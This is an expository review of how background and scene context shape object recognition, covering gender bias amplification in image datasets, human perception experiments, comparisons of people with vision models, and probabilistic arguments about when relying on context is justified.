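Balancing removed nearly all the information about gender from the labels, but much less of it from the model's outputs. Wang and colleagues think this is because a dataset can only be balanced on features that someone has labelled. Suppose a dataset shows equal numbers of men and women cooking, but children often appear in the cooking pictures and, across the whole dataset, appear more often with women than with men. A model may learn to treat children as a sign of cooking, and will then predict cooking too often for women.

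The size of the amplification in the table is uncertain because some of it may come from a difference in the attacker's inputs. The attacker received raw scores for the model's predictions but only yes-or-no values for the labels, and raw scores contain more detail. A slightly raised score for "handbag", for example, may reveal something about the scene even if the model doesn't report a handbag.

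The outputs could also reveal gender through the person's own appearance. To reduce this, Wang and colleagues blacked out the bounding boxes around people and trained the model on the edited images. On COCO, the attacker still guessed gender correctly 64.0% of the time, and amplification fell only to 5.3 points. The F1 score for object recognition fell from 53.8 to 41.8, probably because the boxes also covered things that people were holding or wearing.

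Their own remedy was adversarial training, in which a critic network is trained to predict gender from a late layer of the recognition network, while the recognition network is trained to name objects and make the critic less accurate. This lowered amplification on COCO from 9.9 to 4.6 points and F1 only from 53.8 to 52.5. On imSitu, amplification fell from 20.5 to 6.6 points and F1 from 40.1 to 37.9. The corpus-level constraint did not help by this measure, since amplification in a model that predicted both objects and gender was 12.9 points without it and 13.2 with it. The constraint corrects the proportions in the final answers, which doesn't necessarily remove information about gender from the scores.

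### What remains when the person is hidden

In *Gender Artifacts in Visual Datasets*, Meister, Zhao and colleagues (2022) measured how well a person's gender can be predicted from the rest of a photograph. They trained separate classifiers on several versions of COCO's images to predict whether the captions described the person as male or female. The scores are AUCs, so guessing gives 50%.

| What the classifier received | AUC |
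|---|---|
| Whole picture | 93.4% |
| Picture with the person blacked out along the outline | 79.6% |
| List of the labelled objects in the picture | 75.4% |
| Picture with the person's whole box blacked out | 70.8% |
| White box in the person's place, everything else black | 58.0% |
| Average red, green and blue values of the picture | 58.0% |

The outline reveals something about clothes and hair, so the 70.8% for the box is a better estimate of what the background reveals. That figure still partly reflects the size of the box, because women in COCO tend to fill more of the frame. Average colour probably works because many of the men are on grassy sports fields and many of the women appear in close-up. A classifier trained on COCO with the boxes blacked out also scored 60.7% on OpenImages, another large collection, so not all of these cues are specific to COCO.

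Meister and colleagues conclude that trying to remove gender from pictures is largely futile. They applied a version of the adversarial method that deletes pixels, and 76.8% of the pixels it deleted were in the background. Deleting pixels at random would take an even larger share from the background, since a person fills well under a fifth of the average picture. But the method still removed about a fifth of all background pixels, which a model may need to recognise objects. The researchers recommend that developers keep the gender information, measure results separately for each group and correct the differences.

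They also stress that these cues are not always harmful. Their tests show which cues a classifier can learn when it is trained only to predict gender, and a model trained to find bicycles may never use those cues.

### Object to gender, or gender to object?

Wang and Russakovsky (2021), in *Directional Bias Amplification*, found three faults in the original measure of bias amplification. It ignores negative associations, it doesn't account for one gender being more common overall, and it combines two different kinds of error.

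Ovens illustrate the second fault. Men were in about 71% of the COCO pictures but only 56% of those with an oven, so ovens are associated with women. The original measure classed ovens as male because 56% is more than half. When the model's predictions lowered the male share of oven pictures by 10 points, the measure counted this as a reduction in bias, although the association with women had grown stronger.

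The third fault matters most for context, because an object can distort the prediction of gender, or a person's gender can distort the prediction of the object. Wang and Russakovsky measure these separately, by starting from what is really in the picture:

$$\Delta_{o\to g} = P(\hat g \mid o) - P(g \mid o), \qquad \Delta_{g\to o} = P(\hat o \mid g) - P(o \mid g)$$

A hat marks a prediction. Each quantity is averaged over all object-gender pairs, after its sign is reversed for pairs that appear together no more often than expected by chance.

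Zhao and colleagues had reported that men made up 70% of people with keyboards in the training data but 83% in the predictions. On pictures that contained keyboards, the model predicted "man" 78% of the time, when the true share was 70%. On pictures of men, it predicted keyboards less often than they appeared (0.20% instead of 0.32%), so the excess came from the gender predictions. Some of it may be unrelated to keyboards, since the model predicted "man" too often overall (for 75.6% of pictures instead of 71.2%).

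Changing the score at which the model answers "man" to correct that general tendency lowered the original measure for COCO from 0.040 to 0.001, compared with 0.021 under the corpus-level constraint. The 0.040 figure therefore depended heavily on an arbitrary threshold. Some amplification may have remained, however, because opposite errors can cancel in the average and the measure was still wrong for objects such as ovens.

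The separate measures also explain a puzzling rise in the original bias measure, from 0.010 to 0.019, as the researchers masked more of each person. The object-to-gender part rose from 0.027 to 0.049 because the model had little except the scene to predict gender from. The gender-to-object part fell slightly, from 0.001 to −0.005.

A remedy can likewise reduce bias in one direction and increase it in the other. For one picture, the ordinary captioning model described a man at a market selling bananas. Equalizer corrected the gender, but its caption, about a woman in a red dress holding an umbrella, was still wrong. Wang and Russakovsky found that Equalizer increased gender-to-object amplification for some objects.

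Their measure stayed at zero in simulations by *DPA* (2024) whenever the dataset was balanced, however biased the predictions were. It therefore cannot confirm or refute the finding that balanced data still leads to amplification. *A Woman with a Knife or A Knife with a Woman?* (2025) notes that results from LIC, an established measure for captions, can change with the program that converts sentences into numbers.

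### Bias strength, model size and training time

Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues (2022), in *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification*, tested whether bias amplification is a fixed consequence of the data. They replaced gender with an artificial attribute by inverting the colours of some pictures. They labelled half of the original classes "positive" and half "negative". At one setting, they inverted 20% of the positive pictures and 80% of the negative ones, so that inversion was a useful but imperfect clue to the label. They measured amplification in the gender-to-object direction, with inversion in place of gender.

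- **Bias strength:** Amplification generally grew with the strength of the association, until the association was nearly perfect and left little to amplify.
- **Model capacity:** Amplification was lowest for models of intermediate capacity. Hall and colleagues suggest that weak models rely on whatever is easiest to detect, while strong ones can use both the object and the inversion to become more confident.
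- **Training time:** Amplification was highest early in training, then declined as the model learned the objects, and rose slightly near the end.

When the researchers swapped the roles, so that the model had to predict whether an image was inverted and the object was the misleading cue, the model weakened the association early in training instead of amplifying it. This suggests that a model exaggerates an association mainly when the cue is easier to recognise than what it has to predict. The result fits the caption errors, since a snowy slope is probably easier to recognise than the gender of a distant skier. However, the experiment used tiny images, only two classes and an artificial attribute instead of gender.

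The experiment also found no amplification in balanced data. Given the measure's blind spot, this would have been the result in any case.

### Other attributes and newer models

Vision-language models can answer open questions about a person, so the scene can influence their answers in more ways. *Cultural Counterfactuals* (2026) uses backgrounds that suggest one of eight countries or a low, medium or high socioeconomic status. It asks a model what salary to pay the person for a tech job in San Francisco, or what rent to charge them for a room in Seattle. If only the background differs between two pictures, any difference in salary must come from the background. *Measuring Social Bias in Vision-Language Models with Face-Only Counterfactuals from Real Photos* (2026) instead edits the face, keeps the rest of the photograph the same, and asks which version looks more likely to have a higher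 income or more education. Its prompt tells the model to imitate how society might judge people, so the answers may reflect the model's knowledge of stereotypes more than how it behaves in ordinary use.

*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (2026) uses pictures that remove most evidence of gender from the person's appearance. The pictures are generated and show faceless or obscured figures in settings that each suggest one of 15 occupations, such as firefighter, nurse and chef. A person checked each picture and discarded those with visible signs of gender. Four open models describe what the figure is doing and, separately, guess "male or female". The paper finds that the models suppress female representations. All four are relatively small and date from 2025 or earlier, so the result may not hold for the largest current systems.

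Backgrounds can also distort tests of gender bias. *Bias in Gender Bias Benchmarks* (2025) altered objects and backgrounds in four widely used collections of real photographs. Hiding 10% of the objects, or slightly blurring the background, changed gender-bias scores by up to 175% for models that generate text and up to 43% for CLIP-type models. A large percentage change can be a small difference if the original score was low. Still, a score that changes this much when the people stay the same doesn't measure only how a model treats men and women. The paper recommends publishing these sensitivity results next to every bias score.

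### What the labels record

COCO's gender labels are based on how caption writers perceived the people in the photographs, who were not asked about their gender, so any label may be wrong. The only options are "man" and "woman", so non-binary people cannot be labeled correctly.

The human-written captions used to score models may also contain the bias under study. Burns and colleagues observed that caption writers gave a gender even when the picture did not show one, for example by calling a fully covered snowboarder a man. If the writer guessed from the snowboard, a model that makes the same guess is scored as correct, and one that writes "woman" is scored as wrong even if the snowboarder was a woman. Error rates on such pictures therefore measure agreement with the caption writers. Counting how many of a picture's five captions mention gender helps identify the doubtful cases, and the Equalizer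 model did best when most of the captions mentioned it.

Meister and colleagues go further and call the output of such a classifier nearly incoherent as a prediction of gender. If average colour alone can predict gender better than chance, the prediction may mean little more than the gender usually recorded in captions for people on grass.

### Wrong guesses and unwanted guesses

When a model captions a woman as a man because she is on a snowboard, the error is harmful, and better use of the visible evidence can reduce that harm. A correct guess about a personal attribute can also be harmful if the person never agreed to reveal it, and a more accurate model makes this second harm worse.

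Context matters especially for the second kind of harm because it can expose people who are not in the picture. *Private Attribute Inference from Images with Vision-Language Models* (2024) built a test from apparently harmless Reddit photographs, labelled with the poster's location, sex, age, income, occupation and other attributes. *Who Can See Through You?* (2025) labels similar attributes in COCO pictures with and without identifiable people. Its definitions allow income and sex to be inferred from possessions and style. *Through Their Eyes* (2025) interviewed 17 people about such guesses from social media videos. Seven mentioned income, and one participant said a model had wrongly inferred the occupation "engineer".

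Wang and Russakovsky argue that most systems have no good reason to predict gender. A captioning system could write "person" every time, which would eliminate object-to-gender amplification. The captions would be less like the ones people write, since more than half of the words for people in COCO's training captions are gendered. Developers would still need gender labels, ideally supplied by the people pictured, to check whether the system recognises objects equally well for everyone.

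## How do people use scene context, compared with machines?

The caption writers who called a fully covered snowboarder a man were also relying on context. Since the 1970s, psychologists have studied how people use context, mostly by showing them a picture for a fraction of a second and asking what was in it. More recently, researchers have given the same pictures to people and models.

### Objects shown after a scene

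In a 1975 experiment by the psychologist S. E. Palmer, 64 students looked at a line drawing of a scene, such as a kitchen, then briefly saw a drawing of a single object and tried to name it. ShortCutsTV (2017), a publisher of teaching material, gives the results.

| Scene shown first | Example | Named correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Fits the object | Kitchen, then a loaf | 83% |
| None | A loaf | 63% |
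| Does not fit | Kitchen, then a drum | 49% |
| Does not fit, but the object resembles one that would | Kitchen, then a mailbox shaped like a loaf | 40% |

Seeing a fitting scene raised people's accuracy by 20 percentage points, and seeing an unfitting one lowered it by 14. The scene appeared before the object, so it could not have hidden the object or left odd edges around it, as pasting an object into a scene does. The mailbox result suggests that the scene brings certain objects to mind and that people then accept a rough match in shape.

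### Objects that break the rules of a scene

Biederman, Mezzanotte and Rabinowitz (1982), in *Scene Perception*, put the object and the scene in one drawing and broke the relation between them in five ways. Their examples use a fire hydrant:

- **Support:** the hydrant floats in the air.
- **Interposition:** the building behind the hydrant shows through it.
- **Probability:** the hydrant is in a kitchen.
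- **Position:** the hydrant is in a street, but on top of a mailbox.
- **Size:** the hydrant is larger than a building.

Some drawings broke two or three of these rules at once. Each of the 96 students saw 247 drawings. On each trial, a student read the name of an object and then saw a scene for 150 milliseconds, which is too short to move the eyes to a second spot. A pattern of random lines then replaced the scene, with a dot marking where one of its objects had been. The student said whether that object was the one named.

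Students missed 24.9% of the objects in normal settings and 45.0% of those that broke a rule. They might simply have become less willing to say yes when something looked odd, so the researchers also calculated $d'$, a measure of how well people can tell a present object from an absent one:

$$d' = z(\text{hit rate}) - z(\text{false alarm rate})$$

The hit rate is how often people say yes when the object is there, and the false alarm rate is how often they say yes when it is not. The function $z$ converts each rate to a position on a bell curve. Someone with 75% hits and 17% false alarms has a $d'$ of about 1.6, and someone who guesses at random has a $d'$ of 0. The measured $d'$ was 1.62 for normal objects and fell to 1.14, 0.78 and 0.54 for objects that broke one, two and three rules.

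Interposition was the only rule that could be broken without making objects harder to detect. A hydrant on a mailbox was at least as hard to detect as a hydrant in a kitchen, so a single glance evidently gives people some idea of how the objects in a scene are arranged, as well as what kind of place it is.

The students detected a normal object just as well when something else in the drawing was out of place. A sofa floating over a street, for example, did not affect their detection of the hydrant on the pavement. In the elephant experiment, however, a pasted object sometimes changed the detectors' results for objects it did not touch. That effect was small, and the tests were different, since the students answered a yes-or-no question about one drawn object while the detectors listed everything in a photograph.

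### Seeing or guessing?

A student who recognizes a street but doesn't see the hydrant can still say there is one, because streets often have hydrants, and that answer would count as a detection.

The $d'$ scores do not fully exclude this kind of guessing. The names of objects in their normal settings always suited the scene, but when the right answer was no, 30% of the names did not. A student who saw no individual objects and said yes to every name that suited the scene would have 100% hits and 70% false alarms for normal objects, but no hits for improbable ones. Such guessing cannot explain why objects of the wrong size, or without support, were harder to detect, since "fire hydrant" still suits a street when the hydrant is floating.

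*Does consistent scene context facilitate object perception?* (Hollingworth, 1998) tested this question in four experiments. In the first, people detected objects that fit the scene better than objects that didn't. The advantage disappeared when he controlled for the tendency to say yes, and when people had to choose between alternatives. In the last two experiments, people learned the object's name only after seeing the scene. One showed no effect of the scene, and in the other people did better with objects that did not fit.

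In *Object identification is isolated from scene semantic constraint*, Hollingworth and Henderson asked people to tell apart two examples of the same kind of object, such as two toasters. Knowing the scene doesn't help with that choice, so guessing from the scene could not raise the score. People did no better when the objects suited the scene. This is good evidence that a fitting scene doesn't give people a more detailed view of an object, but the scene could still help them recognize what kind of object it is.

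*The role of contextual materials in object recognition* explains that later researchers mostly switched to asking people to name the object in their own words. In the best-known of these experiments, Davenport and Potter (2004) used colour photographs edited to place a prominent object against a background that did or did not suit it. According to *The Effect of Consistency on Short-Term Memory for Scenes*, each picture appeared for 80 milliseconds, followed by a masking pattern, and people named what they had seen. They were more accurate when the object and background belonged together. *Does object view influence the scene consistency effect?* (2015) reports the same result with new participants.

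Davenport (2007) added a second object to some of the pictures. People named the objects more accurately when the two were related, whether or not they suited the background. The scene and neighbouring objects therefore both affect people, as they do models.

Asking people to name an object avoids suggesting an answer, but they can still guess. Someone who sees a beach and a vague yellowish lump may say "sandcastle" without having recognised one. A stricter test shows people a scene, then has them choose between two objects that suit it equally well, so that they cannot use the scene to guess. At least one such experiment found that people recognised objects better in fitting scenes, so the dispute remains open. Markov and Võ (2025), in *Scene consistency enhances state representations of real-world objects*, report that a fitting scene also helps people represent the state an object is in,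 such as whether a box is open or closed.

The distinction matters less for a comparison with models, because both seeing and guessing can make an answer depend on context.

### How a rough view of the scene could help

For context to help people recognize objects quickly, they must grasp the scene before identifying the objects in it. *To Grasp the World at a Glance*, a review, reports that people who see a scene for 20 to 100 milliseconds can describe few details but usually know its general theme. In the shortest views they can identify only broad categories such as "outdoors", but with slightly more time they can identify a "forest".

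One theory is that this rough impression activates a schema, a stored set of expectations about a kind of place. In an example from *Statistics of high-level scene context*, the schema for a kitchen might bring to mind a refrigerator, a blender and a cutting board. The brain would then need less visual evidence to recognise these objects, and attention would go first to the places where they usually are. The schema would not help people recognise an unexpected object, and they might mistake it for an expected one of similar shape, as they mistook the mailbox for the loaf. The rival view is that the brain identifies objects independently and compares them with the scene only afterwards.

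If schemas include the layout of a place, recognition should depend on how objects are arranged as well as which objects are present. *Spatial context in recognition* (Bar and Ullman, 1996) found that people recognised objects faster and with fewer errors when the objects were in their proper positions relative to one another.

### The same pictures for people and models

In *Putting visual object recognition in context*, Zhang, Tseng and Kreiman (2019) tested people and models on 2,259 COCO photographs with objects from 55 categories. A box first marked where the object would be. The photograph then appeared for 200 milliseconds, and the participant typed one word for the object. The answer counted as correct if it matched one given by other people who had seen the full picture with no time limit. Each of the ten experiments had 80 online participants.

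The researchers also built a model, CATNet, which processes an enlarged crop of the object alongside the whole picture and combines the two over several steps. They trained it only on ordinary photographs and tested it on the altered ones. It chose from the 55 category names, which is easier than coming up with a name unprompted.

People correctly named 14% of the smallest objects and 67% of the largest when everything outside the object's box was removed. The smallest objects were about as wide as a little finger held at arm's length, and the largest were about eight times as wide. Showing the whole scene multiplied people's accuracy by 4.7 for the smallest objects and by 1.1 for the largest. For the model CATNet, the multipliers were 2.5 and 1.05.

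Other experiments in the paper bear on the theory of a rough first view:

- **Blur:** Moderate blurring of the surroundings did not reduce their benefit to people, but heavy blurring removed it.
- **Texture:** Surroundings with the same colours and textures but no recognisable content did not help people, and slightly hurt them.
- **Scrambling:** Cutting the picture into four pieces and shuffling them made no difference. Cutting it into 16 or 64 pieces lowered people's accuracy, while CATNet's fell only with 64.
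- **Timing:** A view of the surroundings for 25 milliseconds, followed by the object alone, was enough to help.

These results fit the theory well. People need to know roughly what the place is and how it is laid out, but not its details. The results do not show whether context affects what people see or what they guess, because participants named the object in their own words.

Not all models use context as similarly to people as CATNet does. DeepLab, an existing model that labels every region of a picture, was almost as accurate as CATNet on large objects, but seeing the surroundings of small objects improved its accuracy much less than CATNet's. All the models did worse than people on small objects.

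### Floating, enlarged and misplaced objects

In *When Pigs Fly*, Bomatter, Zhang and colleagues (2021) recreated Biederman's violations in computer-generated rooms, where a program could change one relation at a time without cutting or pasting. They made 15,773 pictures of 36 kinds of household object. In some, the object floated 25 centimetres above its support. In others, it was two to four times its normal size, or it was somewhere unlikely, such as a microwave in a bathroom. Some pictures showed an object floating somewhere unlikely, and others showed it against plain grey or random noise instead of its normal surroundings.

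Online participants again saw each picture for 200 milliseconds. Every violation lowered their accuracy compared with the normal scene, even enlarging the object, although large objects are normally easier to recognise. When a small object was both floating and misplaced, people did much worse than when it had no surroundings.

The researchers' own model, CRTNet, makes one prediction from the object alone and another from the object and its surroundings. It also estimates how far to trust the first. Its answer is

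$$y = p\,y_t + (1-p)\,y_{t,c}$$

where $y_t$ is the prediction from the object, $y_{t,c}$ is the prediction that includes context, and $p$ is the confidence in the object-only prediction, from 0 to 1. Suppose the object alone gives "mug" a probability of 0.8, but adding the surroundings lowers it to 0.3. If $p$ is 0.9, the final probability is 0.75. If $p$ is 0.2, it is 0.40. CRTNet is therefore built to use context mainly when the object is unclear, which is the strategy that many researchers attribute to people.

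CRTNet lost accuracy under the same violations as people did, and with small objects, every violation left it less accurate than having no surroundings. Across 12 combinations of condition and object size, its scores correlated with people's at 0.89, compared with 0.66 for DenseNet, a convolutional network that received only a crop of the object. However, a version of CRTNet that answered from the object alone also reached 0.89, so the correlation is poor evidence that the full model uses context as people do. Much of the correlation may come from larger objects being easier for both people and CRTNet.

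### Guessing a hidden object

When the object is completely hidden, any success above chance must come from the context. Liu, Sarker and colleagues (2022, since revised) used this test in *Learning to See the Elephant in the Room* to study how people learn which objects belong where. They replaced familiar objects in computer-generated homes with invented ones called fribbles. For example, one fribble might always appear where a microwave would normally be.

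The 160 online participants watched 40 short clips of fribbles in their settings, and some of them also saw the fribbles' names. They then watched new clips in which a black box hid the fribble, and had unlimited time to choose which fribble it was. Even participants who had not seen the names did better than chance, and seeing the names helped only slightly.

The researchers compared people with SeCo, a model that learns from unlabelled pictures to predict an object's representation from its surroundings. SeCo was more accurate than people overall and when most of the surroundings were cut away. People were more accurate than SeCo when the surroundings were blurred or scrambled.

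This does not show that SeCo uses scene context better than people do, because people also had to remember which fribble replaced which object. SeCo had no training on the fribble scenes and applied what it had learned about familiar objects. Some of people's errors were probably failures of memory. Participants who trained for longer in a laboratory scored 9.7 points higher than the online group.

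The comparison shows that a model can infer correctly from context more often than people do in the same test, but it cannot show what happens when the context suggests one object and the picture clearly shows another.

### Can the surroundings override a clear object?

Many researchers suspect that people rely on context when an object is small, blurred or only glimpsed, whereas context misleads models even when the object is in plain view. Bomatter and colleagues report figures that test this directly. They used photographs in which Zhang and colleagues had pasted objects into new scenes, some that suited the object and some that did not. The table shows accuracy on the largest objects.

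| | Original scene | Box around the object only | New scene, fitting | New scene, unfitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 88.7% | 77.4% | 70.7% | 59.0% |
| CRTNet | 92.9% | 83.0% | 87.7% | 66.4% |
| CATNet | 81.8% | 74.8% | 78.9% | 47.6% |
| Faster R-CNN | 71.5% | 64.6% | 64.3% | 55.0% |
| DenseNet, crop only | 74.9% | 74.9% | 67.2% | 63.5% |

People scored 18.4 points lower when a large object was in an unfitting scene than when they saw only the box around it, and CRTNet scored 16.6 points lower. On these figures, unfitting surroundings cause about as many extra recognition errors on large objects for people as for the model.

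Pasting accounts for part of both losses. DenseNet received almost nothing from outside the box and still lost 11.4 points, presumably because of the new pixels and edges inside it. People did worse than with the box alone even when the new scene fit the object. As with the background gap, comparing the two kinds of pasted picture is fairer. The difference between fitting and unfitting scenes was 11.7 points for people, 21.3 for CRTNet, 31.3 for CATNet and 9.3 for Faster R-CNN. CRTNet and CATNet, which were designed to use context, were more easily misled than people, but Faster R-CNN, an ordinary detector, was not. The 2.4-point gap between people and Faster R-CNN is too small to mean much, because each human score has a standard error of nearly three points.

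Object size affected people and CRTNet in similar ways.

| Object size | Gain from the original scene over the box alone: people | CRTNet | Loss from an unfitting instead of a fitting scene: people | CRTNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 45.9 | 32.8 | 12.9 | 33.3 |
| Second | 27.9 | 21.7 | 26.3 | 40.2 |
| Third | 16.9 | 14.9 | 27.2 | 36.2 |
| Largest | 11.3 | 9.9 | 11.7 | 21.3 |

The gain columns support the idea that people rely on context mainly for small objects, but they show the same pattern for CRTNet. People's loss was small for the tiniest objects because they recognised few of these after pasting, whatever the scene.

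There is less evidence about blurred objects. Parikh, Zitnick and Chen (2011) studied people and models on low-resolution images and argue that context is necessary to recognize objects accurately in them. Zhang and colleagues found that blurring an object usually hurt recognition more than blurring everything around it, which shows how much people depend on the object when they can see it.

Viewing time may matter more than any of these. The people in the table had only 200 milliseconds to look, even at the largest objects. The unfamiliar combinations that misled a fine-tuned DINOv3 hardly affected the STRANGE-Bench raters, who listed everything they could identify in a scene. Extra time also helped people recognize objects in unusual poses. People can therefore probably correct a misleading first impression if they keep looking, which a classifier that processes each picture once cannot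 do.

Even so, other versions of DINOv3 lost little more than the raters did, so the evidence supports a difference in degree between people and models. The difference is modest when people only glimpse a scene and can be large when they have time. Measuring it properly would require testing people and current models on the same misleading scenes, with people viewing them for different lengths of time, and published tests of that kind are hard to find.

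## When is it right for a model to use context?

People and models both rely on the surroundings when an object is hard to make out, and this can be the best strategy. Probability theory shows how much weight an ideal observer would give the background, and why a rule with the right weights can still fail in a new place.

### Combining object and background evidence

A picture offers two kinds of evidence about its class $y$: the object's appearance $o$ and the background $b$. If the two are independent given the class, Bayes' rule gives

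$$P(y\mid o,b)\;\propto\;P(y)\,P(o\mid y)\,P(b\mid y)$$

The first factor, the prior, is how common the class is. The second is how often members of the class look like this, and the third is how often they appear against such a background. Dividing each class's product by the sum of all the products gives its probability. An observer who wants to make the fewest mistakes picks the class with the largest product. Independence given the class means that, among pictures of cows, a cow's appearance is unrelated to the background.

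In an invented example, a classifier has to tell cows from camels, which are equally common. The animal's shape points to the right answer in 80% of pictures, so the odds that the answer it points to is correct are 4 to 1. The background, pasture or desert, points to the right answer in 90% of pictures, so its odds are 9 to 1.

| | Share of pictures | Odds for the background's answer |
|---|---|---|
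| Both cues right | 72% | 36 to 1 |
| Only the background right | 18% | 9 to 4 |
| Only the shape right | 8% | 9 to 4 |
| Both wrong | 2% | 36 to 1 |

The optimal classifier always chooses the class that the background suggests, even when the shape suggests another, because the background is still more likely to be right. This makes it correct on 90% of pictures. The shape changes only the classifier's confidence, which is 97% when the two cues agree and 69% when they disagree.

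Now suppose that someone uses this classifier in other places without retraining it.

| How often the background points to the right answer | Classifier from training | Shape alone |
|---|---|---|
| 90%, as in training | 90% | 80% |
| 50%, uninformative | 50% | 80% |
| 10%, reversed | 10% | 80% |

No classifier with these two cues could have done better on the training pictures, and this one would also have scored 90% on a test set from the same source. Whether the rule is harmful depends on whether the correlation is stable, meaning it also holds where people use the classifier. If most pictures come from places like those in training and the rest from places where the correlation is reversed, following the background is still more accurate than following the shape, as long as fewer than one picture in eight comes from the reversed places.

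### The case for context

In the example, shape is equally reliable in every picture, but in real pictures its reliability varies. The shape of a large, well-lit cow might favour "cow" by 1,000 to 1, and a desert background would reduce those odds only to about 111 to 1. A distant brown blur might favour "cow" by 2 to 1, and the same desert would change the odds to 9 to 2 in favour of "camel". An ideal observer therefore relies on the background mainly when the object is small, blurred or half hidden. This calculation does not justify missing a large, clear cow on a beach.

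*Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* argues against dismissing frequent pairings of objects and backgrounds as harmful, and gives one example where context helps and one where it misleads. A CLIP model labelled a tight crop of a car "plug" with 46% confidence, but recognised the car in the whole photograph with 80% confidence. It recognised a cropped apple with 99% confidence, but called it a tennis ball with 89% confidence when given the whole picture. The paper also cites an experiment by Taesiri and colleagues on part of ImageNet, in which a classifier trained on backgrounds correctly labelled nearly 75% of the pictures that a classifier trained on objects got wrong. The backgrounds had holes where the objects had been, which may have helped, but the result suggests that recognition from objects and recognition from backgrounds often fail on different pictures.

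Current models also benefit from natural surroundings. When Bersch and colleagues put objects on black, white or noise backgrounds, accuracy fell by about 12 to 16 percentage points. Some of that loss may have occurred because these backgrounds are strange.

Context can help even before a program has found any object. Contextual priming, a scheme from 2003, measures simple features across the whole scene and uses their correlation with objects to predict which objects are likely to be present, where they will be and how large they will look. In a street scene, for example, a program could search for cars along the road at plausible sizes instead of checking every position at every size. It can still use the pixels at each location to decide whether a car is there.

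Such predictions are more useful when an object is closely tied to its scene. Oliva and Torralba point out that a plate is expected on a table but could also be on a shelf or a wall, while a fire hydrant is always on the sidewalk. Finding a sidewalk therefore narrows the search for a hydrant more than finding a table narrows the search for a plate.

Some objects can't be identified reliably by appearance alone. The European toad and the spiny toad look alike but live in different parts of Europe. In *Presence-Only Geographical Priors for Fine-Grained Image Classification*, Mac Aodha, Cole and Perona (2019) trained a model to estimate how likely each species is from the place and date of a photograph. They multiplied its estimates by those of an image classifier and report a large improvement in accuracy. *RANGE* (2025) compares several ways of representing location, using photographs of 8,142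 species, and adding location improved accuracy with all of them. A location tag contributes to the prediction just as a background does, though it isn't context in the narrow sense because it isn't part of the image.

### The case against

The class with the highest probability is the best answer only if all mistakes are equally bad. Suppose that one motorway picture in 10,000 contains a pedestrian, and that a shape ahead is 1,000 times as likely to appear when there is a pedestrian as when there isn't. The probability of a pedestrian is about 9%, so "no pedestrian" is more likely. But a car should still brake if hitting someone is more than about ten times as bad as braking for nothing.

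In principle, this is a reason to weigh the consequences, not to ignore the motorway. But that requires a reliable probability, and exceptions are rare in the training data too. COCO-Stuff, for example, has only 29 pictures of skis alone, too few to estimate precisely how often that happens. If a combination is missing from the training data, a model may treat it as almost impossible. *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition* shows a cheetah after a snowfall in South Africa, where the snow could lead a model to answer "snow leopard".

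Another objection is that many users want a label to describe what is in the picture, not what is usually there. Mac Aodha and colleagues trained their location model to treat a species as absent wherever nobody had reported it, which they call a very strong assumption. The model helps rule out wrong answers, but it also lowers the probability of a species that has just arrived. A survey that used the model to detect new arrivals would therefore partly repeat earlier records of where species live.

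When a model's label already reflects context, people can also count the same evidence twice. A ranger who knows that bobcats are common at a site might put more trust in the label "bobcat", although the classifier had already used that fact. Programs can make the same mistake. If an image classifier already treats desert scenery as 9-to-1 evidence for a camel, and a location model adds another 9 to 1 because the photograph comes from a desert, multiplying them gives 81 to 1 for what is largely one clue. Mac Aodha and colleagues acknowledge that backgrounds may break the independence assumption in this way, but adopt it anyway.

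Keeping the sources of evidence separate would avoid some of these problems. *Spatial Implicit Neural Representations for Global-Scale Species Mapping* (2023) keeps geography out of the image classifier's training and applies estimates of each species' range only when classifying a new picture. A user looking for species that have newly arrived in an area can leave out the range estimates. The background is harder to leave out because an ordinary network learns about it and the animal together.

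### What makes a cue spurious?

Researchers often call a cue "spurious" when they think a model should not use it, but they mean different things by the word. *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning* (Bell and Wang, 2024) sorts 287 papers on the subject by the reason they give for objecting to a cue. Some papers give more than one reason.

| Objection to the cue | Papers |
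|---|---|
| It does not hold in new data | 126 (44%) |
| It is not relevant to the task | 104 (36%) |
| It is harmful | 80 (28%) |
| A person would not use it | 53 (18%) |
| It is not causal | 12 (4%) |

Many of the papers define the term only loosely, so the counts depend on how Bell and Wang interpreted each paper's definition. Still, the causal definition, the standard one in statistics, is clearly rare in this field.

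By that definition, a correlation is spurious if neither thing causes the other. Bell and Wang use the tides as an example. The brightness of the night and the range of the tide both depend on the phase of the moon, and neither affects the other. Their correlation is therefore spurious, but a non-causal cue can still be reliable. A model could predict the tides fairly well from moonlight and would probably continue to do so.

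Another definition is based on stability. *Spuriosity Didn't Kill the Classifier* (Eastwood et al., 2023) defines a cue as stable if the probability of each class given the cue is the same in every environment. This explains the failure with cows and camels, but someone has to decide which environments to include. As Bell and Wang argue, no cue holds in every conceivable environment, and researchers rarely specify which ones they mean. Taken literally, the definition can count even the object's appearance as unstable. The same blurred shape is more likely to be a cow on a cattle farm than at a camel market, because cows are more common on the farm.

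The easiest definition to apply is that a cue is spurious if it is not part of the object. *Spurious Features Everywhere* (2022) uses a version of this definition, in which spurious features are those that appear together with the object and that the classifier has learned. This makes every use of context spurious, so the paper adds a category of harmful spurious features. It looks for them in real photographs that contain the feature but not the object.

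Which part of a photograph counts as the object also depends on the dataset's labels. Bell and Wang discuss an ImageNet photograph, labelled "tench", of a man posing with a fish he caught. ImageNet has a class for scuba divers but none for anglers or people, so the man can only be background. If it had a class for anglers, he could be the object instead.

Under the last definition, a cue is spurious if the user did not intend the model to use it. Bell and Wang conclude something similar, that spuriousness depends on how the data relate to the researcher's expectations and is rarely a property of the data alone. This explains why researchers disagree, but a developer cannot test for spurious cues until someone has written down which cues the model is intended to use.

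### Writing the intention down

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, offer a way to do so. The analyst names a factor $Z$ that should not affect the answer. A model $f$ is counterfactually invariant to $Z$ if

$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad\text{for all } z, z'$$

If $Z$ is the background, $X(z)$ is the picture as it would have been with background $z$ and everything else unchanged. A background swap is an approximate test of this condition. The definition does not determine what $Z$ should be. According to Veitch and colleagues, whether a dependency is spurious is a "problem-specific judgement".

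In the cow and camel example, a rule that uses shape alone is invariant and is right 80% of the time in every environment. That is lower than 90% but much better than 10%. Veitch and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the invariant model that does best in training is also the best invariant model in other environments where only the non-causal association has changed. They also show that if the association is purely spurious and a further condition holds, no other model has a better worst case.

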